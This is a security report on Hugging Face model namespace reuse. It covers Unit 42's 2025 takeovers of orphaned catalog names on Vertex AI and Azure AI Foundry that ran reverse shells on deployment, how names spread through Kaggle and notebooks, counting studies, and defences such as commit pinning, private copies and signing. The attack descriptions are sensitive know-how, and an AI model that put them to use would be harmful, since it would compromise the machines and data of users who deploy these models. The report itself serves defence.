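Altering weights usefully takes more skill than adding a Python file, although after a transfer the attacker can start from the real model. In both the `qwen2-tiny` and Malspark cases, the attackers wanted to run programs on other people's machines and did not depend on altered weights. These cases are weak evidence of how common altered weights are. Düzgün's scan looked for hostile templates and hidden files, and Antipov reports that Pluto Security found the first wave of the `qwen2-tiny` campaign through backup files the attacker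 had accidentally left in a test account. Neither method would find a model whose only fault was in its weights.

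## The 2025 takeovers on Google Vertex AI and Microsoft Azure AI Foundry

A cloud provider's catalog can contain orphaned model names, as a developer's code can. Unit 42 took over one such name from Google's catalog and one from Microsoft's. When each service deployed its model, the researchers got a command line on the endpoint. Saraf and Balassiano published the results on 3 September 2025.

On both services, the researchers searched the catalog for Hugging Face models whose author's account no longer existed on the hub. They then registered one of the missing account names and uploaded a model under the name listed in the catalog. The model carried a reverse shell, a program that connects from the machine it runs on to the attacker's computer and waits for commands. Attackers often use reverse shells because firewalls tend to block incoming connections and allow outgoing ones.

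### Vertex AI and the green check mark

The green check mark in Google's Model Garden indicates only whether Vertex AI can deploy a model. According to Google Cloud's *Use Hugging Face models*, Google automatically adds the latest and most popular models to the catalog and generates deployment settings for each. Google has also verified the settings for some models, such as `NousResearch/Genstruct-7B`. The page says that a supported model has passed testing and can be deployed, but that Google does not guarantee it is free of malicious code. It advises customers to do their own security checks before using a model in production.

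Programs can also read the result of this verification. Google Cloud's *Use models in Model Garden* gives a filter that lists Hugging Face models with the label `VERIFIED_DEPLOYMENT_SUCCEED`. The label records that a deployment once worked, which stays true after the author has left. It is useful to a customer deploying the model today only if the check is repeated.

Unit 42 found "several" models in Model Garden that Vertex AI still listed as verified after their authors had deleted their Hugging Face organizations. In the one example the report shows, Vertex AI's deployment screen accepts the model, while the author's page on Hugging Face returns a 404.

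The researchers registered one of the missing author names and created a model with the name listed in the catalog. Their screenshot of the new page, with the name blacked out, shows a text classification model with no likes. After that, anyone who deployed the catalog entry would have received the researchers' files.

A customer who checked the model before using it would have had little chance of noticing the takeover. Model Garden links each entry to its model card on Hugging Face so that customers can read the documentation and license. After the takeover, the researchers controlled the linked page, and an attacker in their position could have copied the original description onto it. The page's lack of likes might have seemed odd for a model in Google's catalog.

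When Vertex AI deployed the model, the reverse shell ran and connected to the researchers' server. Unit 42 doesn't say whether the shell was in a pickle file, in remote code or somewhere else, so we can't tell which of the loading software's protections would have stopped it.

The report also doesn't say whether the author had deleted the original model or moved it. The difference affects how many customers a real attacker could have reached, because a redirect could have kept a moved model's entry working until someone else took the name.

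### What the Vertex AI access allowed

Unit 42's researchers reached what they describe as "a dedicated container with a limited scope" within Google Cloud. The container was an isolated environment for running the deployed model. An attacker with a command line there could presumably read the requests the customer's software sent to the model and change the model's answers. Unit 42 does not report reaching other customers, Google's internal systems or the rest of the customer's account.

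Some press coverage made the access sound broader. Hackread's *Model Namespace Reuse Flaw Hijacks AI Models on Google and Microsoft Platforms* says that the team could gain remote access to the platforms, but the evidence for Vertex AI shows access only to one container running one model.

The report doesn't explain what limited the container's scope or how hard the researchers tried to escape it. In two other studies by the same group, code inside Vertex AI could reach more than it should have, which gives some reason for caution here.

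The earlier one, Unit 42's *ModeLeak* (November 2024), describes a team that unknowingly deploys a poisoned model from a public repository. The model could then copy the team's other models, including adapters, the small sets of extra weights that hold the results of an organization's own training. Someone who stole the adapters could reproduce that training and might learn something about the sensitive data behind it. The attack relied on two flaws in Vertex AI. Google has fixed both, according to SC Media's *Google fixes 2 Vertex AI flaws that could lead to privilege escalation*.

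The later test involved file storage rather than names on Hugging Face. Unit 42 explains that when a customer uploads a model with Vertex AI's Python library, the library first places the files in a storage area called a bucket. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a flaw could make the library use an attacker's bucket, giving the attacker about 2.5 seconds to replace the model before Vertex AI read it. The researchers' program did this in 1.4 seconds. Their code ran in the serving container and stole an access token, which in their test environment also gave access to the files of other models in the same Google-managed project.

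The container in the 2026 test was serving a model that a customer had uploaded. Its credentials may have differed from those of the container in the name takeover, so the takeover may not have given the same access. But the test shows that a Vertex AI container dedicated to one model can hold a token that works for other models, so we can't tell from the phrase "limited scope" how much an attacker could have done.

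### The takeover on Azure AI Foundry

In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that Azure AI Foundry's catalog offered more than 10,000 models from Hugging Face.

According to Microsoft's *Deploy models from HuggingFace hub to Azure Machine Learning online endpoints*, Hugging Face creates and manages the list of models, which Microsoft offers to its customers as a "community registry". When a customer deploys a model, the endpoint downloads the weights directly from Hugging Face, because Azure doesn't host them. Microsoft's support doesn't cover the registry itself, and its staff refer questions about Hugging Face's software to Hugging Face.

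A new owner can therefore replace a model that was safe when it entered the catalog, without any change to the catalog entry.

Unit 42 checked the author names on the catalog's Hugging Face models and again found "several" that nobody held, although customers could still deploy the models. The researchers registered one of the names and uploaded a model with a reverse shell, which ran on deployment. Their screenshot shows them querying the endpoint for its host name, the user it was running as and its environment variables, which are settings a program receives at startup and sometimes include passwords or keys.

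The researchers describe their access on Azure in stronger terms than their access on Vertex AI. They had the endpoint's permissions, which they say gave them an initial access point into the user's Azure environment. What an attacker could do with that access depends on the permissions the customer has given the endpoint. An endpoint that only answers requests may have little access to anything else.

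Azure customers have to give an endpoint access to secrets if they deploy a Hugging Face model that users must request permission to download. Microsoft tells these customers to store a Hugging Face access token as a secret and to create the endpoint with a setting that allows access to the default secret stores. Code running on such an endpoint might be able to read the token. The researchers don't report trying this or describe moving from the endpoint to any other part of an Azure account.

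Entries in Microsoft's catalog have version numbers, and the documentation's example deploys version 25 of `bert_base_uncased`. The Azure takeover also shows that a version number doesn't always guarantee particular files, although a customer could reasonably expect it to. The researchers' new repository had none of the old one's commits, so the deployment should have failed if the catalog had requested a specific old commit.

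It is harder to explain how the reverse shell got past Microsoft's rules on file formats. According to the same documentation, Azure supports Hugging Face models only if their weights are in safetensors format and they don't need remote code. Those rules should block the two easiest ways to run a program from a model repository. The documentation doesn't date the rules, so they may have been introduced after the test. Or Microsoft may have checked models when they entered the catalog but not again at deployment. The researchers could also have used a flaw in the loading software, but a report of this kind would normally mention that.

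If the second explanation is right, it would also apply to malware scans. Microsoft said in May 2025 that Hugging Face had scanned all of its models in the catalog. A scan of the original author's files does not cover files that a new owner uploads later, so someone would need to scan the repository again before each deployment.

### From the demonstrations to a real attack

Both demonstrations show that a stranger could register a name from a major provider's catalog and have the provider run the stranger's code. Unit 42 names no affected organization and reports no malicious takeover of a catalog model. It removed the reverse shells from both repositories after the tests.

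A real attacker would have had to wait for a customer to deploy the model after the takeover, which might have taken a long time if the model was obscure. The attacker could easily have found suitable names, because both catalogs were open to customers and anyone can look up an author on the hub.

An endpoint that was already running would have had the original files, at least at first. On Azure, customers can set an endpoint to add machines automatically when demand rises, for example when processor use goes above 70%. Microsoft doesn't say whether an added machine downloads its own copy of the weights from Hugging Face. If it does, the added machine could load a new owner's files even though nobody had redeployed the endpoint. The researchers did not test this.

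The number of customers at risk is also hard to estimate. The report describes the number of vulnerable models in each catalog only as "several", and it doesn't name the ones the researchers took over, so outsiders can't look up how popular they were. Several models would be a very small share of the more than 10,000 on Azure. They might still matter if one was widely used, but we don't know whether any was.

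Palo Alto Networks has a commercial interest in how readers judge this risk, and its report offers the company's paid cloud and AI security assessments in both the opening summary and the conclusion. This is a reason for caution about the report's broader language, such as calling the problem a "fundamental flaw" in the AI supply chain. It is less of a reason to doubt the takeovers, because the report describes each step and includes screenshots, and Legit Security had already shown in 2023 that strangers could register the old names of popular accounts.

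Garrett Calpouzos, a researcher at the software security company Sonatype, told Hackread that the problem is essentially "repo-jacking by another name" rather than a new risk. He pointed out that some other software platforms already put placeholder packages at deleted names so that attackers can't claim them. The underlying weakness is old, as he says, but the 2025 work added evidence that it extended to managed cloud services, whose customers may assume that Google or Microsoft has dealt with such problems for them.

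### How names spread from one catalog to another

The third catalog in the study was Kaggle, where Unit 42 found several Hugging Face models whose names a stranger could claim. Unit 42 does not describe taking one over, so the evidence for Kaggle is weaker than for the other two services.

In May 2025, Hugging Face (2025) announced that Kaggle would automatically create a page for a Hugging Face model when someone ran a notebook that referred to it, if no page existed yet. A notebook is a document that mixes text with code, which Kaggle runs on its own machines. Private models don't get a page. Public notebooks appear on the model's page as examples.

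Suppose a teacher had used `TarnAudio/birdcall` in a public notebook while TarnAudio still existed. Kaggle would have created a page for the model and listed the notebook there. Two years later, after a stranger had registered the name TarnAudio, a student could find the notebook and run it. The student would get the stranger's files without having visited Hugging Face or heard of TarnAudio.

This depends on the notebook fetching the model from Hugging Face when it runs, which it apparently does. According to the announcement, Hugging Face was still working on a way to use its models in Kaggle competitions that require notebooks to run offline. That work would hardly be needed if Kaggle already kept its own copies.

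Vertex AI's Python library can hide a model's origin in a similar way. Unit 42 calls this kind of spread a "leak chain". It also found claimable names in model cards, documentation and example notebooks, and people copy code from all of these.

A name may therefore be in use in many places that its former owner doesn't know about. An author who wants to delete an old account can search their own code for the name, but has no practical way to find every catalog entry and notebook that uses it. Protection in one catalog also doesn't extend to the others. When the report came out, Google was already blocking orphaned models on Vertex AI, but the researchers still described the models on Kaggle, which Google also owns, as an immediate risk to users.

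### What Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face did

Unit 42 says it reported the problem to Google in February 2025, about seven months before publication. According to Unit 42, Google responded by scanning the catalog daily for models whose author is gone, and Vertex AI no longer deploys the models the scan finds. Google's page on Hugging Face models describes a daily malware scan but doesn't mention one for missing authors.

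In November 2025, Google announced further changes (Salva, 2025, *Expanding support for AI developers on Hugging Face*). It would check every Hugging Face model in Model Garden using its own threat intelligence and that of its security subsidiary, Mandiant. It would also keep copies of Hugging Face models on its cloud, which the announcement presents as a way to cut download times from hours to minutes. The announcement does not mention the takeovers.

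The researchers say they also disclosed the problem to Microsoft and Hugging Face, but they give no dates and describe no action by either company. Neither company seems to have published a statement about the study. SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* quotes nobody from Google, Microsoft or Hugging Face, and reports only one response, Google's scan. SC Media also describes a response only from Google.

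Hackread is an exception. It says both Google and Microsoft have taken steps to address the issue, but it doesn't say what Microsoft did or where the information came from. The claim may be true, or it may be a loose summary of the report, which credits only Google with a specific change.

Hugging Face had known about the reuse of names since Legit Security contacted it in 2023. According to Legit Security's *Tens of Thousands of Developers Were Potentially Impacted*, the hub's official advice then was to pin a specific revision, so that the download fails if somebody else takes over the name. This advice suits developers who write their own loading code, but it is less useful to someone who deploys a model by pressing a button in a cloud catalog, because the provider has written that code.

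Microsoft later changed how it delivers some of its Hugging Face models to customers. In May 2025, before the study came out, it had said it would work with Hugging Face to store certain weights on Azure. Hugging Face's *Features & Benefits*, an undated documentation page, lists this as available for some models.

The two companies went further with Foundry Managed Compute, a service they announced at Microsoft's Build conference in 2026. Hugging Face (2026) says that Microsoft downloads each model's weights from the hub once, checks them against the model card and stores them on Azure, so a deployment no longer needs to contact Hugging Face. Models in this collection must use the safetensors format, and Microsoft excludes custom code unless it has rigorously reviewed that code. Hugging Face gives security and private networking as the reasons for this design and doesn't mention the reuse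 of names. It also doesn't say whether the older community registry, whose endpoints download weights directly from the hub, now works the same way.

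## How many projects and deployments refer to names that can be claimed

There is no exact count of the software that depends on orphaned model names. Unit 42 reported "thousands" of susceptible open-source repositories on GitHub and "several" claimable models in each of the catalogs it examined. In a 2023 search, Legit Security found tens of vulnerable accounts but didn't count the projects that used their models. No later count seems to have appeared by December 2026.

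Unit 42 says the GitHub projects include well-known ones with many stars and some from prominent organizations in the industry. It doesn't name them, so outsiders can't tell how many are widely used and how many are old student projects.

A public list of claimable names would have helped attackers. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) examines a related risk, in which language models suggest software packages that don't exist and attackers register the invented names. Somebody registered a name printed in an earlier version of the paper, although the package was empty. Still, Unit 42 could have given a total without naming any project.

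*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) found 169,314 applications on GitHub that explicitly imported Hugging Face models in February 2026. If the "thousands" of susceptible repositories number between 2,000 and 10,000, they would equal roughly 1% to 6% of that total. The comparison is rough because the two searches ran at least five months apart and probably used different rules.

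### Unit 42's search of GitHub

Unit 42 searched GitHub for code that calls the library functions for fetching Hugging Face models. It extracted the model names from those repositories and checked whether each author's account had disappeared from the hub and its name could be registered. The results include both deleted models and models that had moved before their old author's account disappeared.

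Unit 42 doesn't explain how it determined that thousands of names were open to registration. It describes registering names only for its cloud demonstrations, so its figure may include some that Hugging Face has blocked without announcing it.

Unit 42's results may also include false matches. In *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search in June and July 2025, using 355 loading patterns from 26 Python libraries, and found 239,586 repositories. They checked 383 of the matching files by hand, and 73 (19%) were false positives. Some had the loading call inside a comment, some called a function of the same name from an unrelated library, and the rest were demonstration files or copies of someone else's package. Unit 42 doesn't report a check of this kind.

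Banyongrakkul and colleagues then kept only Python projects with recent activity and at least five stars or five forks, and removed coursework and tutorials. That left 10,260 repositories. Automated code analysis confirmed that 4,067 of them loaded a model from the hub.

That last step would work badly for orphaned names. The team matched the names in the code against a list of the 1.8 million models on Hugging Face in June 2025. A model that its author had already deleted would not be on the list, so a project that used only that model would presumably not be counted. A study of orphaned names has to keep the names that don't match and find out why.

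Other limits make a count too low. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of how open-source applications replace discontinued language models, notes that GitHub's commit search returns at most 1,000 results per query, so the study's counts are lower bounds. A code search with a similar limit would also undercount unless the researchers split it into many narrow queries. Public searches miss private code, and most companies keep their production code private.

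Unit 42's method would also miss any name that a stranger had already claimed, because the author's page exists again. The hub records when each model was created, which could help find these cases. If a line of code from 2022 refers to a repository that the hub dates to 2025, the name may now belong to someone else, or the original owner may have deleted the model and uploaded it again.

### References that are hard to find

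A loading call often contains a variable instead of the model's name, so a search limited to loading calls would miss the name. One of Unit 42's screenshots shows a program that takes the model name as a command-line option and uses a claimable name as the default.

Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *Software Dependencies 2.0*, a study of 401 GitHub projects that use models for their main functions. When the name was not in the call, they traced the code by hand to a settings file, another function or a command-line argument. In 236 of the projects (59%), only the source code named the models, so a search of the documentation and settings files would have found nothing. Settings files that did contain a name rarely specified its hub, which matters because GitHub repositories also have names of the form owner/project.

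Some references, such as claimable names in model cards, documentation and example notebooks, have no effect until someone copies them into a working program. Unit 42 advises developers to search comments too.

A model's files can also refer to another model. An adapter works only on top of a particular base model, and its settings file gives the base model's identifier. Suppose WrenLab publishes an adapter that teaches `TarnAudio/birdcall` to recognize owls. When a developer loads the adapter by name, the library may also fetch TarnAudio's model, even though the developer's code mentions only WrenLab. If a stranger registers TarnAudio, the library may then fetch a model the stranger uploaded, even if WrenLab is still active and trustworthy.

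*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) maps links between models on Hugging Face. Of the 33,870 models it identified from which other models derive, 1,612 (just under 5%) had been deleted. One of these, the image generator `runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5`, had 3,038 broken references.

These figures show how many links can outlast a model, but not how many names a stranger could claim, because an author can delete a model and keep the account. Many of the links also only record ancestry, since a fully retrained model has its own complete weights and doesn't need to fetch its parent. But the map leaves out many links, because fewer than 30% of models on the hub have a listed parent.

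Ajibode and colleagues surveyed 95 people who reuse Hugging Face models in their applications, and only 31% said they trace a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent.

Software packages can also spread references to a model beyond the repository that names it. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched GitHub for the exact names of 16,977 models that a security scanner had flagged as unsafe. They found 3,757 of the names in 5,040 repositories. Of these repositories, 111 also published packages, mostly container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. Someone who installs such an image may never see the code that names the model.

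Unlike Unit 42's method, searching for exact names also finds names in settings files, default arguments and documentation. But it requires a list of names, which Nguyen and colleagues got from a database run by the security company Protect AI. Nobody has published an equivalent list of orphaned names.

### From references to programs at risk

Unit 42's opening summary includes "thousands of open-source projects" among the places where an attacker could run code. Its search supports a narrower claim, that thousands of repositories contain a name whose author is gone. To estimate how many programs an attacker could actually reach, a researcher would need to know:

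- how many repositories refer to a model on the hub
- how many of those references leave out a fixed version
- how many of the remaining references name an author who no longer has an account
- how many of those author names Hugging Face would let a stranger register
- how often anyone runs the code

The total can shrink a great deal along the way. In this example all the numbers are invented:

| Condition, added to those above it | Repositories left |
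|---|---|
| The code names a model on the hub | 10,000 |
| It doesn't fix the model's version | 9,000 |
| The model's author no longer has an account | 300 |
| Hugging Face would release the author's name | 200 |
| Somebody ran the code in the past month | 20 |

Stopping at the third row would give a count of 300 susceptible repositories, 15 times as many as an attacker could have reached that month.

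Only 47 (12%) of the 401 projects that Yasmin and colleagues studied stated a model version, so the second condition probably removes few repositories. The share with full protection is likely lower than 12%, because the researchers also counted tags, which an owner can move to different files. They also included models from PyTorch Hub.

Researchers counting claimable names can't exclude the ones that Hugging Face has blocked, because blocked names look the same as free ones. The package registry npm makes some blocked names easier to recognize by putting visible placeholders where it has removed malware. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* found 13 such placeholders among the package names that language models suggested.

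How often the code runs is the hardest thing to measure. GitHub lets owners mark a repository as archived, but many abandon a project without doing so. In *When the Model Retires*, under 1% of the matching repositories were marked as archived. In 149 of Yasmin and colleagues' 401 projects, users can choose between several listed models, so an orphaned name may be an option that nobody selects.

The model that Nguyen and colleagues found referenced most often was a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing software. It appeared 976 times in 350 repositories, mainly in automated tests. Keeping only non-test Python files reduced their count of repositories from 5,040 to 817. That filter suited their study of how developers use models in applications, but there is less reason to exclude tests from a count of reclaimable names, because automated tests run code, often after every change to a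 project, on machines that may hold passwords or access keys.

Multiplying average shares from different studies would overstate the number of live programs at risk, because abandoned projects are more likely than active ones to contain an orphaned name and less likely to be running.

Maintained projects can also contain orphaned names. Banyongrakkul and colleagues compared 2,814 pairs of successive releases from projects that use models and found a change of model in 406. Projects changed their ordinary software libraries about three times as often. They also tended to add new models without removing the old ones, so a well-maintained program can keep a model name for years.

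Even an accurate final count would not measure the possible damage, because the last 20 repositories in the example might all be hobby projects on single laptops, or one might be a library that runs on thousands of servers.

### Stars and downloads

Researchers, including Unit 42, often use GitHub stars to describe how important a project is. A star shows that a user bookmarked the project at some point, but people can star projects they never run, and they seldom remove the star when they stop using one. A project with 10,000 stars may therefore have few users left, and a company's internal fork may be heavily used without having any stars.

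Download counts are an unreliable measure of current use. A model's total may consist mostly of downloads from years before its author left. A server that has cached a model may use it constantly without downloading it again. Once an author deletes a model, its page and download count disappear.

Hugging Face is in a much better position to measure current use because its servers receive the requests that programs still make for names whose owners have left. It could count how many different machines request each of these names in a month. That count would still miss machines in offline mode and include some test systems. Hugging Face doesn't seem to have published such a figure.

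### Reused addresses of Spaces

In the closest published measurement, Gu and colleagues examined how often deleted Spaces, the small web applications on Hugging Face, leave behind web addresses that a stranger could take over.

Such takeovers depend on hyphens, which let different pairs of account and Space names produce the same address. One address in the study begins `cagliostrolab-animagine-xl-3-1` and belonged to an image generator from the account `cagliostrolab`. An account called `cagliostrolab-animagine` could get the same address by naming a Space `xl-3-1`, and an account called `cagliostrolab-animagine-xl` could get it by naming a Space `3-1`.

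An attacker can register one of these accounts and wait for the owner to delete the original Space. On websites that embed that Space, the attacker's page would still load from a Hugging Face address, so visitors might trust a request for their passwords.

Gu and colleagues collected data on 938,602 Spaces up to December 2025. About 47% had names whose hyphens made this kind of collision possible. For nearly all of those, at least one of the account names an attacker would need was still available.

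The 5,069 deletions counted over 30 days in April and May 2025 equal about 0.5% of the 938,602 Spaces. The real monthly share was probably a little higher, since the hub likely had fewer Spaces in spring than by the end of the year.

Gu and colleagues searched the source code of web pages with a search engine called PublicWWW to find out who still used the deleted Spaces. They found 152 websites that embedded Spaces. Nine of these, or about 6%, embedded a deleted Space whose address a stranger could claim. They call this a lower bound because PublicWWW doesn't find every site. That is true of the count, but the percentage could be higher or lower among the sites they didn't find. They managed to contact eight of the nine sites.

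None of these rates applies to models, whose identifiers become available only when the author deletes or renames the account. The count of 5,069 deletions doesn't measure how many accounts disappeared, so 0.5% a month can't be used to estimate how fast model names become orphaned.

The 6% figure can't be applied to model names either, because it is a share of public websites, and the software that loads models is mostly on servers and private computers. Developers may repair a failed model download faster than a website owner notices an empty frame, or they may notice nothing if a redirect still works. The study does show that people delete things while others still depend on them, and that some links to the deleted things remain long enough for a researcher to find them.

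### Evidence of real attacks

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public record of a confirmed attack that used a reclaimed model name. A case that appeared only in a company's private incident report or a small news outlet would be easy to miss.

One security vendor, Aviatrix, says that researchers identified the problem in early 2024 and that "threat actors" used it to upload malicious models. This is weak evidence of a real attack, because Aviatrix's description closely follows research that Unit 42 published in September 2025 and uses the same name for the technique, "model namespace reuse". Aviatrix is more likely to be retelling that research with the wrong date than reporting a separate incident.

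Researchers carried out the well-documented takeovers, registering `sberbank-ai` in 2023 and the two catalog names in 2025. Criminals published harmful models on Hugging Face in the 2026 malware campaigns, but they apparently used ordinary accounts.

Software packages offer a rough comparison. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* reports that about 1% of the package names invented by language models had been registered within six months, and that at least one of the new packages carried malware. The paper warns against inferring a motive from a registration alone, since researchers and defenders also reserve names. The new holder of an old Hugging Face account name may likewise be an attacker, a researcher or somebody who liked the name.

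The lack of known cases is only modest evidence that attacks are rare, because investigators could easily miss that an attacker had reused someone else's name. A malware scanner can detect a harmful file without showing that the account name once belonged to somebody else. Hugging Face would then remove the account, and any report would describe an ordinary malicious upload.

An affected machine might hold better evidence, because its cache could contain commits from both owners. If the earlier commit were missing from the history of the repository now at that address, an investigator would have good reason to ask whether the name had passed to a new owner.

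## How users can protect a deployment

Developers can control which files their programs accept, though not who registers an old author name. They can pin a model to one version, keep a private copy of it, or check who signed it. An audit shows which models to protect first.

### Pinning a model to a commit hash

Suppose the university's monitoring station loads TarnAudio's bird model with the first of these two calls. The second call is the same except that it pins the model:

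```python
model = AutoModel.from_pretrained("TarnAudio/birdcall")

model = AutoModel.from_pretrained(
    "TarnAudio/birdcall",
    revision="3f9c1e7a5b2d8046e1c7f09a4d63b8e25a71c0df",
)
```

Developers can load a specific version of a model by using the commit hash from its history on the hub. Hugging Face recommends this as an extra precaution for models that come with their own code, since the code may have changed.

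A stranger then registers TarnAudio and publishes a new `birdcall`. The first call requests the latest version on `main`, so the hub returns the stranger's files. The second call requests a specific commit, which the stranger's repository doesn't contain, so the download fails. If the station has already cached that commit, the library loads the original model from disk.

The stranger could make the second call succeed by uploading the original repository with its full history, which anyone who cloned it before the deletion would have. But the call would then load TarnAudio's original files. Any harmful change would have to go into a new commit with a different hash, which the pinned call would not load. To get harmful files to the station, the stranger would need to put them in a commit with the same hash as the pinned one, and nobody has a practical way to do that.

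A branch or tag name in the `revision` argument does not protect a deployment if a stranger takes over the repository's name. The stranger's repository has its own `main` branch, and the stranger can attach a tag called `v1.0` to any commit in it. After the takeover, a call with `revision="v1.0"` loads the stranger's files, even though it looks pinned in the code.

Few projects pin their models properly. In *Silent Injection*, Hinds and Kammel examined the top 50,000 open-source repositories on GitHub and found 1,668 that use Hugging Face's libraries. They rated 1,618 unsafe, 48 partially safe and 2 safe. Their standard is strict, because they treat branches and tags as unsafe and also check calls that load datasets and tokenizers. The figures show how few projects would be protected if someone else took over a repository's name, but they don't measure how many are exposed today.

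A program usually loads the tokenizer in a separate call, which needs its own commit hash and is easy to forget. Bandit, a free security scanner for Python, has a check called *B615* (added in version 1.8.6) that flags model, tokenizer, dataset and file downloads that specify no revision or only a branch or tag.

### Limits of pinning

Pinning stops a version from changing but doesn't make it safe. If someone else has taken over the model's name and a developer then pins the latest hash from its page, the developer pins the new owner's version. Inspecting the files first helps, but it can't guarantee that loading them is safe. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws in model-loading software promoted as secure, all of which let a model run code. A pinned deployment also misses the original author's corrections until somebody updates the hash.

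A commit hash covers only one repository, but a model's configuration can point to Python code in another. The second repository may belong to a different author, who could also delete their account. Some programs therefore let users pin the code separately. In vLLM, a program for running language models on servers, `--revision` pins the model and `--code-revision` pins the code.

Pinning a model may not pin the other models named in its settings file. For example, pinning WrenLab's owl adapter keeps the text of its settings file from changing, including the name `TarnAudio/birdcall`, but the library may still fetch the latest version of whatever model now has that name.

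A developer who sets all the pins correctly still depends on the loading software to apply them. Corgea's *vLLM's Artifact Pin Decay allows pinned deployments to load unpinned code* describes a flaw in which vLLM applied a pin to only some of a model's files. With the speech model Kimi-Audio, vLLM loaded the main weights from the pinned version but the part that processes sound from the repository's default branch. For some models that keep their code in another repository, vLLM ignored the separate pin for that code.

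A flaw like this would give a stranger a reason to upload the original history after all. The main weights would load from the original commit as expected, but the sound-processing part would come from the stranger's latest version. MITRE's *CVE-2026-47155* (2026) records that vLLM 0.22.0 fixed the flaw. An assessment in the record from June 2026 lists no known exploitation.

Pinning also doesn't keep a deleted model available. A machine without a saved copy still can't download it, whether or not someone else has taken the name. The failed download is much less harmful than loading files a new owner could have tampered with, but it can still stop a service from starting.

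### Keeping a private copy

An organization can avoid both problems by keeping its own copy of the model. Unit 42 recommends this for sensitive and production systems, and advises scanning and checking the model before copying it. The copy can be on a local disk, in cloud storage or in an internal registry, a private server that provides models to the organization's own programs. If the author later deletes the account, the deployment is not affected.

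Some internal registries still depend on the hub. JFrog's *Hugging Face Repositories* describes two ways to use its registry, Artifactory. A "local" repository holds models that the organization has uploaded. A "remote" repository fetches models from Hugging Face when a program requests them, then keeps copies. Developers can switch to either without changing their loading calls by setting `HF_ENDPOINT`, which controls where Hugging Face's library sends its requests.

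When a program requests a model from a remote repository without a revision, Artifactory saves the latest version under `main`. After a takeover, that would be the stranger's version. The organization would still have the earlier versions and could retrieve them by hash, but an unpinned program could already have loaded the new one. Calls to a remote repository therefore need to be pinned, just as calls to the hub do.

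A local repository doesn't have this problem, but the organization has to control who can write to it. In Artifactory, anyone with permission to overwrite files can replace a model by uploading it again under the same version number.

The copy also has to be complete. A private copy of WrenLab's adapter doesn't help much if its settings file still makes the library download TarnAudio's model from Hugging Face. The simplest test is to start the program on a machine with an empty cache and no access to Hugging Face. If it fails, something is missing from the copy.

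Storage is the most obvious cost. A language model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and an organization that keeps old versions for comparison needs space for those too. Copies can also slow a service down. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, timed how long a service took to start with a file of this size:

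| How the machine gets the model | First start | Later starts on the same machine |
|---|---|---|
| Download from private file storage | 39 minutes | 41 minutes |
| Container image that the machine keeps | 76 minutes | 12 seconds |

With private file storage, the machine downloaded the whole model again at every start. The container image took about twice as long the first time because the machine wrote the data to disk twice. Later starts needed no download. The test ran on one machine with a fairly slow disk, so the ratios are more useful than the times. Kliukovkin also wrote the code for the faster method, but the test data are public.

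Updating takes staff time, because somebody has to notice when the original author fixes a fault, check the new version and copy it. An organization that doesn't assign this work to anyone will end up running old models with known faults.

### Checking who signed a model

Pinning relies on the hub to return the right files for a given hash. A digital signature lets the user's own machine check the files and who published them, wherever the files came from.

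Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) propose in *Position: Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* that authors sign the models they upload to hubs. They built a tool for this on Sigstore, a service for signing open-source software. To sign `birdcall`, a TarnAudio developer would log in with an account at a provider such as Google or Microsoft. Sigstore would issue a certificate linking that account to a temporary key, usually valid for only a few minutes. The developer's software would then compute a hash of the model's files, sign it with the key and record the signature in a public log. TarnAudio would have no key to keep safe afterwards, and it could watch the log for signatures it didn't make.

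The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) turned this work into a standard format in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that the signature covers a list of files with a hash for each one. The list can include weights, configuration files and tokenizers. If anyone changes a listed file, the signature check fails. Model authors can sign with Sigstore or with their own keys and certificates.

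A signature protects only the files that the publisher signed. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and settings that works when the publisher has signed only files such as the weights. Signing the complete release would block the attack, but the paper reports that publishers on open hubs rarely do this. A signature also doesn't cover a quantized version made by somebody else, because quantization produces new files.

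A stranger who takes over TarnAudio's name can also produce valid signatures, so the user has to tell the verification software which identity to expect, such as an email address, and which provider confirms it. The check then fails if anyone else signed the model. The university needs to record TarnAudio's identity before the takeover, since the stranger can put any address on the new model card.

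The program also has to reject models with no signature because, as Kliukovkin points out, an attacker who controls where the files are stored can delete the signature. Such an attacker could also supply an older signed version with known faults, or a different model from the same signer. The user should therefore check the model's name and version as well as the signer.

A Sigstore signature doesn't record which site delivered the file. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) treats this as a gap, because users can't tell whether a file came from the registry they intended. But it is an advantage when a model moves. TarnAudio's signature would still be valid after the transfer to CorvidWorks, both at the new address and in a private copy. CorvidWorks would presumably sign later versions under its own identity, so the university would have to decide whether to accept that identity too.

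The signer's identity can itself be a name that someone else later acquires. If TarnAudio signs with an email address and later lets its web domain expire, whoever buys the domain might be able to sign as TarnAudio. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that hubs could confirm authors' identities themselves, which would make signing easier. But if Hugging Face did this using account names alone, a stranger who registered an old name would also get its signing identity. To prevent this, the hub would need to give each account a permanent identifier that it never reuses.

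Most of the time needed to sign a model goes to computing its hashes. On a powerful server, Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed and signed a 14-gigabyte model in 1.4 seconds and a 2.3-terabyte one in about 32 minutes. Kliukovkin found that hashing a 140-gigabyte file during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while hashing it afterwards added 53%.

**Adoption by 2026.** Some large publishers have started signing models. NVIDIA signs all the models it publishes in its NGC catalog, according to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026). The security company HiddenLayer, which helped write the OpenSSF standard, says Kaggle is adopting it too. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), also promotes signing.

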